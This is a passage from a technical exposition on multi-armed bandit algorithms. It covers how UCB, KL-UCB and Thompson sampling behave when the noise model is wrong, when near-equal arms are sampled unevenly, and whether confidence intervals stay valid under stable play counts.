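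For a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, the better arm's bonus is small by the end, so the formula is more accurate. The typical regret in this table is (1 + b) · 2 log T / Δ. The third column is T^(−(1+b)), ignoring constants and other factors that change more slowly than a power of T. The last column is the earlier estimate of how often UCB gets stuck, extended to a bonus of √(2(1 + b) log t / n).

| b | Typical regret | Order of the chance of linear regret, ignoring constants | Estimated chance for UCB |
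|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 0.25 | 46 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 11 million |
| 0.5 | 55 | 1 in a million | 1 in 160 million |
| 0.75 | 64 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 billion |
| 1 | 74 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 29 billion |

The extra exploration isn't worthwhile if the only goal is to minimize expected regret. Raising b from 0 to 0.25 adds about 9 to the regret of every run and, by the last column, prevents about 1.3 stuck runs per million. Preventing one loss of 5,000 therefore adds about 7 million in regret across all runs. This makes sense only for someone who considers a stuck run about 1,400 times worse than its regret indicates, or 20 times worse if the third column were exact. A stronger reason for a positive b is that it protects against rewards that are noisier than the algorithm assumes.

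Tuning for average regret can even lead experimenters to explore less than the theory allows. In Salomon and Audibert's simulations, values of ρ below 0.5, down to 0.2, generally gave lower average regret than 0.5 itself for horizons up to 100 million rounds. Since ρ = (1 + b)/2, b is negative for these values, and expected regret eventually grows as a power of T. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 could greatly reduce the high quantiles of regret on difficult problems, where the best arm's lowest reward is below the second-best arm's mean. On easy problems, it raised those quantiles considerably.

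### A failure probability fixed in advance

An experimenter can also choose an acceptable failure probability δ and set the bonus to match. For K Gaussian arms with variance 1, let

L = log(2KT/δ)

and use a bonus of √(2L/n) throughout the run. The average of n rewards differs from its mean by more than this with probability at most δ/(KT). Adding over all arms and all possible play counts shows that every interval holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

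When they all hold, the best arm's index is never below μ*, and a worse arm's index is never more than two bonuses above its own mean. The algorithm can therefore play a worse arm only while 2√(2L/n) is at least Δ, so it plays that arm at most about 8L/Δ² times. The general bound in *Demonstration Experiments* gives the same kind of guarantee if ψ is the constant δ/(2T).

With two arms, a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, choosing δ = 0.01 guarantees a regret of at most about 243 in 99% of runs. For δ = 10⁻⁸, the bound is about 464. The bound less than doubles although the permitted failure rate is a million times smaller, because δ enters only through a logarithm. The guarantee is very cautious on this problem, since the chance of a stuck run with δ = 0.01 is about one in a billion by the estimate used for the table.

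The experimenter must choose δ before the run, since it sets the bonus from the first round. A bonus chosen for δ = 0.01 does not guarantee a regret bound that fails in at most one run in a million. If she keeps δ fixed as T grows, the bound on expected regret also contains a term δΔT, which is linear in T. UCB-H avoids this by using, in effect, a δ that falls as a power of T.

The guarantee does not cover the remaining runs, which are at most a fraction δ of all runs, so their regret could be as high as the maximum, ΔT. These runs can be worse than UCB1's failures because, with a preset δ, the bonus of an unplayed arm does not grow. If the best arm's index falls well below the worse arm's mean, the algorithm will almost certainly not play the best arm again in that run.

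## What happens when the noise model is wrong

An algorithm's bonus depends on what its designer assumes about the rewards. KL-UCB for Gaussian arms needs their variance, and most other algorithms need some limit on how far rewards deviate from their means. Designers often estimate these quantities from limited data or carry them over from an earlier problem. If the rewards are noisier than assumed, the best arm is more likely to give low rewards early on, and the regret tail becomes heavier.

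An algorithm with a tail exponent of −1 loses consistency if an error in the noise model raises the exponent at all. The expected number of plays of the worse arm is the sum of P(N₂(T) > x) over x from 0 to T − 1. If these probabilities fall as 1/x, the sum grows as log T. If they fall as x^(−a) with a below 1, it grows as T^(1−a), which is too fast for a consistent algorithm. Bernoulli arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 have an exponent of −1.32 under KL-UCB, which leaves some margin, but the exponent for nearly equal Bernoulli arms is close to −1.

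### Twice the assumed variance

Suppose KL-UCB assumes Gaussian rewards with variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². Its bonus is √(2σ² log t / n). As before, the algorithm leaves the best arm unplayed until about round x if that arm's average y after m plays provides log x of evidence against it:

m(μ₂ − y)² / (2σ²) = log x.

The algorithm weighs this evidence by the assumed variance, but the probability of such a low average depends on the true one and is about exp(−m(μ₁ − y)² / (2σ₀²)). Substituting for m gives x to the power

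−(σ²/σ₀²) · (μ₁ − y)² / (μ₂ − y)².

The last factor again approaches 1 for very low averages, so the exponent is −σ²/σ₀². Fan and Glynn prove that this exponent is exact for any two means and state the same result for Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors on the means.

If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the exponent is −1/2 and the expected number of plays of the worse arm grows roughly as √T. If it is four times the assumed one, the growth is roughly T^(3/4). Even if the true variance is only 10% higher than assumed, the exponent is −0.91 and expected regret grows roughly as T^0.09, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log T.

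In Fan and Glynn's general formula for independent rewards, the exponent depends on the best arm's noise but only on the worse arm's mean, so extra noise on the worse arm does not change the exponent. An error in the best arm's noise model is therefore hard to detect from a failed run, where nearly all the data come from the worse arm.

Successful runs also don't show that the noise model is wrong. Fan and Glynn prove that whenever the arms' averages converge to their means, the number of times KL-UCB plays a worse arm, divided by log T, converges to the constant for the assumed noise. With a gap of 0.5 and an assumed variance of 1, an ordinary run of 10,000 rounds therefore has a regret of about 37 whether the true variance is 1 or 2.

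The table applies the earlier estimate for stuck runs to this example with a true variance of 2. The lower figures count only runs that get stuck after one very low reward. The higher figures add the probabilities of getting stuck after two plays, three plays and so on.

| Horizon | Regret in an ordinary run | Chance of a stuck run | Regret this adds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 37 | 4 to 11 in 10,000 | 2 to 5 |
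| 10⁸ | 74 | 2 to 4 in a million | 85 to 195 |
| 10¹² | 111 | 1 to 2 in 100 million | 5,000 to 10,000 |

At 10,000 rounds, stuck runs are several hundred times more common than with the correct variance, but they still add little to the average regret. They dominate it only in much longer runs. An experimenter who judged the algorithm by its average over 10,000 rounds would probably not notice that the variance was wrong.

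Fan and Glynn checked the exponents by simulation, using means of 0.1 and 0 and a version of KL-UCB that assumed a variance of 1. They raised the true variance σ₀² from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5 and plotted log P(N₂(T) ≥ 0.8T) / log T against T. Each curve levelled off at −1/σ₀². For a variance of 4 the limit is −0.25. Ignoring slower factors, this corresponds to a failure in one run in ten at 10,000 rounds, compared with one in 10,000 when the variance is 1.

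### Poor rewards that come in spells

The assumed distribution can be exactly right for each single reward and the algorithm can still fail too often, if successive rewards from an arm are correlated. Fan and Glynn's main example is the first-order autoregressive or AR(1) process, in which an arm's rewards follow

X(t) = α + βX(t−1) + W(t),

where β is between 0 and 1 and the W(t) are independent Gaussian noise. A low reward then tends to precede another low one. They give both arms the same β and the same noise, and they set KL-UCB's variance to the true variance of a single reward. The tail exponent is then at least

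−(1 − β)/(1 + β),

so the tail is at least this heavy. For β = 0.3 the bound is −0.54, and expected regret grows at least roughly as T^0.46.

The bound comes from the variance of an average. Over many plays, the average of AR(1) rewards varies as much as if the rewards were independent with a variance (1 + β)/(1 − β) times larger. For β = 0.3 this factor is 1.86, so a moderate correlation is nearly as harmful as doubling the variance. The correlation doesn't make a single terrible reward more likely, but it multiplies the variance of the average of two rewards by 1.3, and this factor approaches 1.86 as more consecutive rewards are averaged.

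Fan and Glynn did not prove a matching upper bound for AR(1) rewards, but in simulations with β between 0 and 0.9 the exponents approximately matched the lower bound, which suggests that the bound is exact. At β = 0.9 the exponent in the bound is only −0.05, so the probability of failure hardly falls as the run gets longer.

They proved an exact tail exponent for rewards that follow a Markov chain with finitely many values, under a mild condition on the transitions. In their example, rewards are 0 or 1, and the better arm succeeds 80% of the time in the long run, but its chance of success depends on its previous result. The algorithm is KL-UCB designed for independent Bernoulli rewards, and the last three columns give the tail exponent for different gaps.

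| Success after a failure | Success after a success | Gap 0.12 | Gap 0.10 | Gap 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.41 | −1.34 | −1.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.825 | −1.06 | −1.00 | −0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.80 | −0.76 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.49 |

The streak calculation for Bernoulli arms reproduces these values. With a gap of 0.10, the worse arm fails 30% of the time, so each failure of the better arm adds −log 0.3, or 1.20, to the evidence against it. If the better arm succeeds only half the time after a failure, each further failure multiplies the streak's probability by 0.5. The exponent is therefore −(log 0.5 / log 0.3), or −0.58.

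In this example, expected regret grows as a power of T once the better arm is more likely to fail again after a failure than the worse arm is to fail in general. The correlation between successive rewards in the second row is only 0.125, but that is enough to reach this threshold when the gap is 0.10 and to exceed it when the gap is 0.04.

These results depend on Fan and Glynn's simplifying assumption that an arm's rewards evolve only when the algorithm plays the arm. Under this assumption, a poor spell can't pass while the algorithm is playing other arms. But a server slowed by a temporary overload may well have recovered by the next time the algorithm tries it. In such cases, long gaps between plays weaken the correlation, and the tail is probably lighter than the formula implies.

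### Enough exploration for noisier rewards

The version of KL-UCB that divides the divergence by 1 + b can restore the lost margin. For Gaussian rewards, this division has the same effect as assuming a variance of (1 + b)σ², so the exponent becomes

−(1 + b)σ²/σ₀².

Fan and Glynn prove that expected regret stays logarithmic whenever rewards are independent and their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance (1 + b)σ². As before, the algorithm in exchange plays each worse arm at up to 1 + b times the original rate. With b = 1, the true variance can be up to twice what the designer assumed. If it is larger still, the exponent rises above −1 and expected regret again grows as a power of the horizon.

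Whether the margin lowers average regret depends on the horizon. In the example with a gap of 0.5 and a true variance of 2, setting b = 1 raises ordinary regret at 10,000 rounds from 37 to 74, while the stuck runs it prevents would add at most about 5 to the average. At 10⁸ rounds, ordinary regret rises by 74, but the stuck runs would add between 85 and 195. The extra exploration therefore lowers the average only at the longer horizon, though at the shorter one it still protects against the rare loss of 5,000.

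A similar guarantee holds for Markov rewards if their correlation is not too strong for the chosen b. The better arm in the last row of the table succeeds half the time after a failure. When the gap is 0.10, b = 0.74 is enough to bring its exponent back to −1. But the guarantee has to hold for every gap, however small, which requires 1 + b to be at least log 0.2 / log 0.5, or about 2.3.

Fan and Glynn have only simulation evidence that the remedy works for AR(1) rewards. Their proofs use bounds on finite averages that general reward processes lack. They set 1 + b to 1.1 times (1 + β)/(1 − β), aiming for an exponent of −1.1, and ran the modified algorithm for 10,000 rounds with β set to 0, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45. The exponents were slightly below −1.1 in all four cases. At β = 0.45, 1 + b is 2.9, so in a long run the algorithm would play the worse arm nearly three times as often as ordinary KL-UCB.

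### How far to overestimate the variance

Misspecification is arguably not a serious problem, because a designer who is unsure of the variance can assume a larger one. This is sound advice for long runs, since assuming twice the true variance doubles ordinary regret, whereas assuming half of it makes expected regret grow as √T.

Choosing the larger value is difficult. For non-Gaussian rewards, the relevant quantity is the variance proxy, the variance of a Gaussian whose tail bounds also cover the rewards. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) describes two common ways to obtain it. Hoeffding's lemma gives an upper bound on the proxy when rewards are bounded, but this bound can be very loose. The variance of the observed rewards is simpler to use, but it generally underestimates the proxy, which is at least as large as the true variance and often larger.

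The loose bound can lead to far more exploration than necessary, for example when an algorithm chooses between two advertisements with click rates of 0.02 and 0.01. The variances of the clicks are below 0.02, but Hoeffding's lemma gives a variance proxy of 0.25 for any reward between 0 and 1. A UCB algorithm that uses this proxy plays the worse advertisement about 5,000 times per unit of log T, while KL-UCB for Bernoulli rewards plays it about 320 times.

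A UCB algorithm for Gaussian rewards can fail badly even when it uses the rewards' true variance. Suppose two servers complete 98% and 97% of requests, and the algorithm uses the better server's variance, 0.0196. If that server's first request fails, its average is 0 and its index at round t is √(2 × 0.0196 × log t), which does not reach the other server's success rate of 0.97 until about round 27 billion. This happens in about 2% of runs, and the algorithm then does not try the better server again within any realistic horizon.

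Fan and Glynn's general formula gives a tail exponent of about −0.16 for this case. The variance is small because failures are rare, and a Gaussian with this variance would almost never produce a reward as low as 0. The algorithm therefore treats one failure as overwhelming evidence against the server. The smallest variance proxy that covers the server's rewards is about 0.12, six times their variance. With Hoeffding's proxy of 0.25, the algorithm would return to the server around round 7, and Bernoulli KL-UCB would do so around round 33. In this case, modeling the shape of the rewards works better than adjusting a variance.

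Overestimation also has to allow for dependence between rewards. The variance of single rewards doesn't measure this dependence, so doubling a correct estimate of that variance may not be enough if the rewards are strongly correlated.

### Learning the variance during the run

An algorithm can also estimate each arm's variance along with its mean. If the rewards really are Gaussian, the unavoidable cost of not knowing the variance is modest when the gap is small compared with the noise. The KL divergence in the Lai-Robbins bound becomes

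½ log(1 + Δ²/σ²)

instead of Δ²/(2σ²). For a gap of 0.5, a variance of 1 and T = 10,000, this gives about 83 plays of the worse arm rather than 74.

Honda and Takemura (2013) proved in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* that Thompson sampling can attain this bound, but only with a suitable prior. Among priors proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α), the method is optimal for every α below 0, which includes a uniform prior on either the variance or the standard deviation. It is not optimal with the reference prior (α = 0). With the Jeffreys prior (α = 1/2), expected regret grows as a power of T, even though that prior is optimal when the variance is known.

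The failure begins with two rewards from the best arm that are both low and almost equal. The algorithm infers from their closeness that the arm has very little noise, so it is nearly certain that the arm is poor. Suppose the two rewards differ by δ and their average is a below the other arm's mean, which is already well known. Under the Jeffreys prior, when δ is small, the chance per round of trying the arm again is about

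δ² / (16a²).

If an arm's two rewards average −0.5 and differ by 0.01, and the other arm is at 0, the algorithm has a 1 in 40,000 chance of playing the arm in each round, so it most likely never plays it again in a run of 10,000 rounds. With the reference prior, the chance would be about 1 in 300. If the arm's true mean is 0.5 and its variance is 1, two rewards at least this low and this close together occur in about 4 runs in 10,000.

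The power of T also follows from these formulas. A wait of more than x rounds requires δ to be of order 1/√x, and the probability that two rewards are this close is proportional to δ. The wait therefore has a tail exponent of −1/2, and expected regret grows at least as fast as √T. Honda and Takemura's proof gives the same rate for a simplified problem in which the algorithm knows the worse arm exactly. With α below 0, the algorithm plays each arm more times at the start and returns more readily to an arm whose rewards happen to be close.

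Honda and Takemura noted that the high expected regret under the Jeffreys and reference priors comes from "an enormously large regret" in a small share of runs, and that the method performs well otherwise. They thought it might suit a designer who wants good results with high probability and can accept occasional failure. But their positive result requires Gaussian rewards, so it would not justify applying the same method to the two servers.

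### When there is no limit on the noise

*Bandit algorithms* (Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2020) proves that a consistent algorithm cannot achieve logarithmic regret when its designer knows neither the shape of the rewards nor any bound on their variance. The theorem covers the class of all bounded rewards with an unknown bound, all sub-Gaussian rewards with an unknown variance proxy, and two broader classes, one of which includes heavy-tailed rewards. If an algorithm is consistent over any of these classes, its expected regret divided by log T goes to infinity on every problem in that class with a suboptimal arm.

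The proof uses the Lai-Robbins bound. In these classes, every suboptimal arm's reward distribution has a nearly identical alternative with a much higher mean. Suppose an arm's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. An alternative could draw from the same distribution with probability 0.999 and otherwise give a reward drawn uniformly between 1 and 300. Its mean is about 0.65, but the KL divergence from the original distribution to the alternative is only about 0.001. Ruling out the alternative would take about log T / 0.001 plays, or more than 9,000 at T = 10,000. Making the large reward rarer and bigger reduces the divergence further, so no multiple of log T is enough.

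An algorithm with logarithmic regret for a variance proxy of 1 must therefore be inconsistent over sub-Gaussian rewards in general. Fan and Glynn point out that this result does not identify the problems on which the algorithm fails or cover narrower classes such as Gaussian rewards. For KL-UCB, their exponents identify those problems and cover those classes.

Ashutosh and colleagues show that consistency is possible with slightly more than logarithmic regret. Their R-UCB algorithm adds a bonus of

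√(f(t) log t / n),

where f is a function that grows without limit but more slowly than any power of t. Since Gaussian KL-UCB has 2σ² in place of f(t), R-UCB in effect raises its assumed variance as the run goes on. For sub-Gaussian rewards, its expected regret is eventually at most 4f(T) log T / Δ plus a constant for each worse arm. With f(t) = log t, a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, the assumed variance reaches 4.6 and an ordinary run has a regret of about 170 instead of 37.

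The weakness of this design is that its bound applies only after f(t) exceeds 8σ². With f(t) = log t, this takes about 3,000 rounds for a variance of 1, but about 9 million for a variance of 2. The requirement is stricter than necessary, since by Fan and Glynn's formula f(t) = 2σ² is enough for an exponent of −1. But even reaching 2σ² would take nearly 500 million rounds for a variance of 10.

A rough estimate of σ shortens the wait. Ashutosh and colleagues suggest f(t) = 8σ² + h(t), where h is another slowly growing function that still protects the algorithm if the estimate is too low. They tested this on two arms, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 10, the other with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Using an estimate of 8 for σ, they set f(t) = 512 + log t, and the algorithm's average regret over 200 runs was lower than with f(t) = log t alone.

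The experiment supports using prior information, but it hardly tests the growing term, because the logarithm adds only about 9 to f(t) by round 10,000. The constant provides almost all the protection. A value of 512 corresponds to an assumed variance of 256, well above the true 100, even though the estimate of σ was too low.

A second algorithm, R-UCB-G, is meant for heavy-tailed rewards, where a single extreme value can ruin an average. It counts any reward larger than f(t) in absolute value as zero and adds a larger bonus. Its regret bound applies only when log f(t) is greater than 2/Δ. With a gap of Δ = 0.5, that takes about 5 × 10²³ rounds if f(t) = log t and about 1,600 if f(t) = log² t. Even with f(t) = log² t, the bound at 10,000 rounds is still far above 5,000, the largest regret possible. In the paper's simulations on Gaussian arms, actual regret was well below the bounds, and R-UCB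 did better than R-UCB-G.

More recent work also tries to avoid assuming a known noise level. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) describes UCB variants that use truncated means or medians of group averages and don't require knowledge of the tail parameters. By the theorem of Ashutosh and colleagues, such a method cannot both be consistent and achieve logarithmic regret over all the heavy-tailed rewards they consider, so its guarantee must restrict the rewards in some other way. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) gives an algorithm for unknown variance that does not have to estimate the variance in each round, but explicitly requires the variance of the squared noise to be at most a fixed multiple of the variance of the noise. This excludes noise that is almost always negligible but very occasionally enormous.

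## How unevenly algorithms sample nearly equal arms

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same problem can differ considerably even if neither has gone wrong. When the gap between the arms' mean rewards is fixed, UCB and Thompson sampling each play the worse arm about the same number of times in nearly every long run. When the arms are almost equal, Thompson sampling may split its plays evenly in one run and give nearly all of them to one arm in the next. This adds far less regret than a stuck run, but it matters for analysing the data afterwards or treating the options fairly.

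### The ordinary spread of regret

Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, studied the regret of runs that identify the best arm correctly. For two Gaussian arms with variance 1 and a fixed gap Δ, they proved that under both UCB and Thompson sampling

R(T) / log T → 2/Δ

with probability 1. This is a strong law of large numbers for regret, and its limit is the Lai-Robbins constant. They also proved a central limit theorem, which states that

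(R(T) − (2/Δ) log T) / ((2/Δ)√(2 log T))

approaches a standard normal distribution. For a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, these formulas give the mean of 37 and standard deviation of 17 quoted earlier.

The spread comes from the worse arm's rewards. If that arm has averaged m after n plays, UCB plays it again when log t reaches about n(μ₁ − m)²/2. Each play raises this threshold by Δ²/2 on average, or 0.125 for a gap of 0.5. A reward one unit above the arm's mean lowers the threshold by Δ, or 0.5, so UCB makes about four extra plays before the threshold returns to where it would have been. The best arm's rewards hardly matter, because an average over nearly T plays is very accurate.

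The bell curve describes losses within a few multiples of √(log T) of the mean, while the 1/x tail describes the far larger losses of stuck runs. The strong law also holds with probability 1, even though some runs are stuck at any given horizon. The chance of being stuck at round T is about 1/T, so the chances at rounds 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on have a finite sum. With probability 1, a run is therefore stuck at only finitely many of these rounds and eventually recovers, but its earlier losses remain in R(T). If a run with a gap of 0.5 loses 1,000 early on, R(T)/log T stays more than 10% above its limit until log T reaches about 2,500.

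The central limit theorem also holds for other reward distributions with finite variance. If the algorithm assumes a variance of σ² and the worse arm's true variance is σ₂², regret has a mean of about 2σ² log T / Δ and a variance of about 8σ²σ₂² log T / Δ². In the example, doubling the worse arm's variance from 1 to 2 therefore raises the standard deviation from 17 to 24. Extra noise on the best arm makes the tail heavier but doesn't change the mean or the standard deviation.

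The normal curve is only approximate at realistic horizons. Fan and Glynn simulated a million runs of 2,000 rounds with a gap of 0.3. Their theorem predicts a mean of 169 plays of the worse arm and a standard deviation of 87, but a normal curve with those values would make the number of plays negative in about 2.6% of runs. The simulated distributions were skewed to the right, more so for Thompson sampling than for UCB. The predicted mean and standard deviation were good approximations for UCB but less accurate for Thompson sampling, even after 50,000 rounds.

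### How UCB divides its plays

If the gap shrinks as T grows, the algorithm may not have time to find the better arm. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, worked out what UCB does in this case. Their theorem covers two arms with rewards between 0 and 1 and a bonus of √(ρ log t / n), where ρ is above 1. If the gap is much larger than √(log T / T), the better arm's share of the plays approaches 1. If the gap is much smaller, the share approaches 1/2. For a gap of √(θ log T / T), it approaches the number λ that solves

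1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = √(θ/ρ).

The equation comes from setting the two arms' indices equal. UCB plays the arm with the higher index, which lowers that index, so the two indices stay close. By the end of the run, each arm's average reward is near its true mean, so the worse arm's bonus must exceed the better arm's by about the gap between the means.

Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, extended this to any number of Gaussian arms. With variance 1 and a bonus of √(2 log T / n), arm i gets about

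(1/√n\* + Δᵢ/√(2 log T))^(−2)

plays, where n\* is the number that makes these counts add up to T. For two arms and T = 10,000, the formula gives the following values.

| Gap | Plays of the worse arm | Lai-Robbins rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,190 | 184,000 | 42 |
| 0.03 | 2,830 | 20,500 | 85 |
| 0.057 | 1,700 | 5,700 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 880 | 1,840 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 74 | 31 |

The Lai-Robbins rate greatly overestimates regret when the gap is small. Han and colleagues prove that it is accurate only when every gap is large compared with √(K log T / T), which is about 0.043 here. Regret is largest at a gap of about 0.057. Kalvit and Zeevi show that UCB1's regret at the hardest gap is about 0.32√(T log T), so better analysis cannot remove the logarithmic factor from its worst-case bound.

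Sampling converges to these shares very slowly. By a rough calculation, when two arms each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, an arm's share under UCB1 has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points at T = 10,000 and still about 6 at T = 10⁸. Kalvit and Zeevi suspect that seeing such slow convergence in simulations led earlier researchers to conclude wrongly that the share has no fixed limit.

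### Thompson sampling as an urn

Under Thompson sampling the share may really have no fixed limit. Suppose two arms always pay 1, but the algorithm does not know this and starts with a uniform prior on each success rate. After n₁ successes, the posterior density for arm 1 is (n₁ + 1)x^(n₁). After n₂ successes, a draw for arm 2 is below x with probability x^(n₂+1). The probability that arm 1 has the higher draw is therefore

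∫₀¹ (n₁ + 1) x^(n₁) · x^(n₂+1) dx = (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2).

Pólya's urn follows the same rule. It starts with one red and one blue ball, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Both arms are equally likely to be chosen first, but the arm chosen first has a 2/3 probability of being chosen again on the second round.

Each sequence of T choices with k plays of arm 1 has probability k!(T − k)!/(T + 1)!. There are T!/(k!(T − k)!) such sequences, so every k from 0 to T has the same probability, 1/(T + 1). As T grows, the distribution of arm 1's share of plays approaches uniform on [0, 1]. In about 20% of runs of 10,000 rounds, one of the two identical arms gets fewer than 1,000 plays, and a share below 10% is no less likely in longer runs.

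If both arms always pay 0 instead, the probability of choosing arm 1 is (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). The algorithm then tends to choose the arm it has played less, and each arm's share of plays approaches 1/2. The two cases differ because the prior has a mean of 1/2, and each play moves an arm's posterior mean away from 1/2 towards the observed reward. The arm with more plays therefore has the higher posterior mean when rewards are 1 and the lower one when they are 0.

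Kalvit and Zeevi proved both results, but only for constant rewards. They also simulated 20,000 runs of 10,000 rounds with identical Bernoulli arms. As the success rate rose from 0, the distribution of arm 1's share of plays quickly spread from 1/2 towards the uniform distribution. Thompson sampling with Gaussian priors also divided its plays unevenly between arms with equal means. They call this incomplete learning, but the algorithm loses no reward, unlike a greedy rule that abandons the best arm, because these arms are equally good.

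When the arms represent people, uneven sampling may put some of them at a disadvantage. Kalvit and Zeevi discuss several applications, including a platform that assigns similar jobs to workers. Thompson sampling could give nearly all the work to one of two equally good workers because of early luck, whereas UCB would divide it roughly evenly.

### When the gap is no larger than the noise

A gap of c/√T between two arms' mean rewards adds up to c√T over T rounds. The noise in the total reward is also of order √T, so it can obscure the gap throughout the run, and the problem is about equally hard at every horizon T. If we measure time as a fraction of T and divide reward totals by √T, the accumulated noise approaches Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk, as T grows. Results of this kind are called diffusion approximations.

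Kalvit and Zeevi prove that UCB gives each arm half the plays in the limit, so the reward totals behave as if it had alternated between the arms. Realised regret divided by √T is approximately normal, with mean c/2 and variance (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the arms' variances. This variance comes entirely from noise in the rewards, not from how UCB divides its plays.

Wager and Xu and, separately, Fan and Glynn derived diffusion limits for Thompson sampling in 2021. By Kalvit and Zeevi's account, the limits are solutions to stochastic differential equations, and numerical solutions show that an arm's share remains random. The choice probabilities show why. With Gaussian arms of variance 1 and a flat prior, the algorithm picks arm 1 with probability

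Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, m₁ and m₂ are the arms' averages, and n₁ and n₂ are their play counts. Once both counts are a sizeable fraction of T, the numerator and the denominator are both of order 1/√T. Their ratio therefore depends on luck, however long the run is. The resulting probability determines how quickly each arm collects new rewards, and those rewards change the averages in turn.

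Most of these results assume a prior variance that shrinks as T grows, so that the prior weighs as much as a substantial part of the data. Kalvit and Zeevi object that the versions of Thompson sampling with good regret use a fixed prior variance, a case that only one of Fan and Glynn's theorems covers.

UCB avoids this feedback because its bonus is √(2 log T) times the typical error in an average, or about 4.3 times at T = 10,000. Nearly equal arms then have nearly equal indices only if they have been played a similar number of times. Thompson sampling's random draws are no more spread out than the errors in the averages, so they cannot outweigh those errors as UCB's bonus does.

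Uneven sampling has a limited effect on regret. At an exact tie, regret is zero however the algorithm divides its plays, and at a gap of c/√T, regret over T plays ranges from 0 to c√T.

### Why confidence intervals need predictable counts

Uneven sampling does more harm to statistical analysis. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for an arm's mean is the arm's sample average plus or minus 1.96σ/√n, and it relies on n being independent of the rewards.

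Suppose an experimenter compares an arm to a known payoff, and the arm's true mean equals that payoff. She plays the arm 100 times and gives up if its average is more than 1.96 standard errors below the payoff. Otherwise she plays it 300 more times. She gives up in only 2.5% of runs, but her 95% confidence interval misses the true mean in about 7% of runs instead of 5%. If the average is far too low after 100 plays, she stops collecting the data that could correct it, and if she continues, it can still be too low after 400. An average that is too high can cause a miss only after 400 plays, because she never stops early for a high average.

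A condition that Lai and Wei introduced in 1982 for regression rules this problem out. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, apply it to bandits and call an arm stable if there is a fixed sequence n\*(T), growing without limit, such that

N(T) / n\*(T) → 1 in probability,

where N(T) is the number of times the algorithm has played the arm. The sequence may depend on T and the reward distributions but not on the luck of a particular run.

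Stability is enough because the noise in each new reward has mean zero given everything that came before, even though the algorithm chooses when to play the arm. The sum of this noise is a martingale with accumulated variance σ²N(T). The central limit theorem for martingales requires this variance to be close to a fixed number, and stability ensures that it is. The average's error, divided by σ/√N(T), is then approximately normal, and the usual interval is valid. Without stability, the noise and the count it is divided by can depend on each other, so their ratio may not be normal.

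Khamaru and Zhang simulated UCB and an ε-greedy rule on two Gaussian arms with equal means. The ε-greedy rule played a random arm 10% of the time and the arm with the highest average otherwise. Over 5,000 runs, the standardised error was close to normal under UCB but clearly not under the ε-greedy rule. Halder and colleagues found that confidence intervals from Thompson sampling covered the true mean less often than they should when two Gaussian arms were equal.

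If the gap is fixed, the strong law makes Thompson sampling stable too, with n\*(T) = 2 log T / Δ² for the worse arm. This stability fails when the arms are tied or nearly tied. A test of whether two treatments differ has to be reliable in exactly that case, because its false-positive rate is the chance of finding a difference when there is none.

### Which algorithms are stable

Khamaru and Zhang prove that UCB with a bonus of √(2 log T / n) is stable when the number of arms is fixed. The rewards must have tails no heavier than a fixed Gaussian's, and every gap must be small compared with √(log T), so that the algorithm keeps returning to every arm. Arms may tie, and gaps may shrink as T grows. The result also holds for a growing number of arms, provided the number grows more slowly than any power of T and enough arms are nearly as good as the best.

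Han and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with the same variance for every arm and prove a stronger form of stability, in which the average of |N(T)/n\*(T) − 1| also goes to zero. Their bounds apply at finite horizons, but the main error term, of order √(log log T / log T), shrinks so slowly that simulations are a better guide for 10,000 rounds. In their simulations with two arms and 3,000 rounds, the average play counts closely matched the formula.

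Other versions of UCB can lose this property. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, study rules whose regret on the hardest problem is of order √(KT), without UCB's logarithmic factor. The first of these, MOSS, has a bonus of

√(max(0, log(T/(Kn))) / n),

which falls to zero once an arm has had T/K plays. They prove that MOSS and eight related rules are unstable. Five of the nine results are for sub-Gaussian rewards with a variance proxy of 1, and the other four are for KL-based rules with one-parameter exponential families. They also cite earlier work in which UCB-V was sometimes unstable.

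Comparing the bonuses suggests why MOSS is unstable. When two equal arms have each been played n = T/4 times, MOSS's bonus is 0.83/√n, which is less than one standard error of the average when the variance is 1. Much of the rest of the run therefore depends on luck. UCB's bonus at the same point is 4.3/√n for T = 10,000. UCB's extra exploration adds a logarithmic factor to its regret on the hardest problem, but it also keeps its play counts predictable.

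Two of the nine rules, ADA-UCB and KL-UCB++, also attain the Lai-Robbins constant. Fan and Glynn's law of large numbers for optimized algorithms therefore implies that their play counts are predictable when the gap is fixed, so their instability must come from tied or nearly tied arms. Praharaj and Khamaru leave open whether any algorithm can be stable and also avoid the logarithmic factor.

Thompson sampling becomes stable if its draws are more spread out. In the simulation by Halder and colleagues with equal arms, their logarithmic increase in the posterior variance brought the intervals' coverage back to the intended level. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* allows any multiplier s that grows without limit, as long as s(log T)²/T goes to zero. It bounds the expected plays of a worse arm by a constant times

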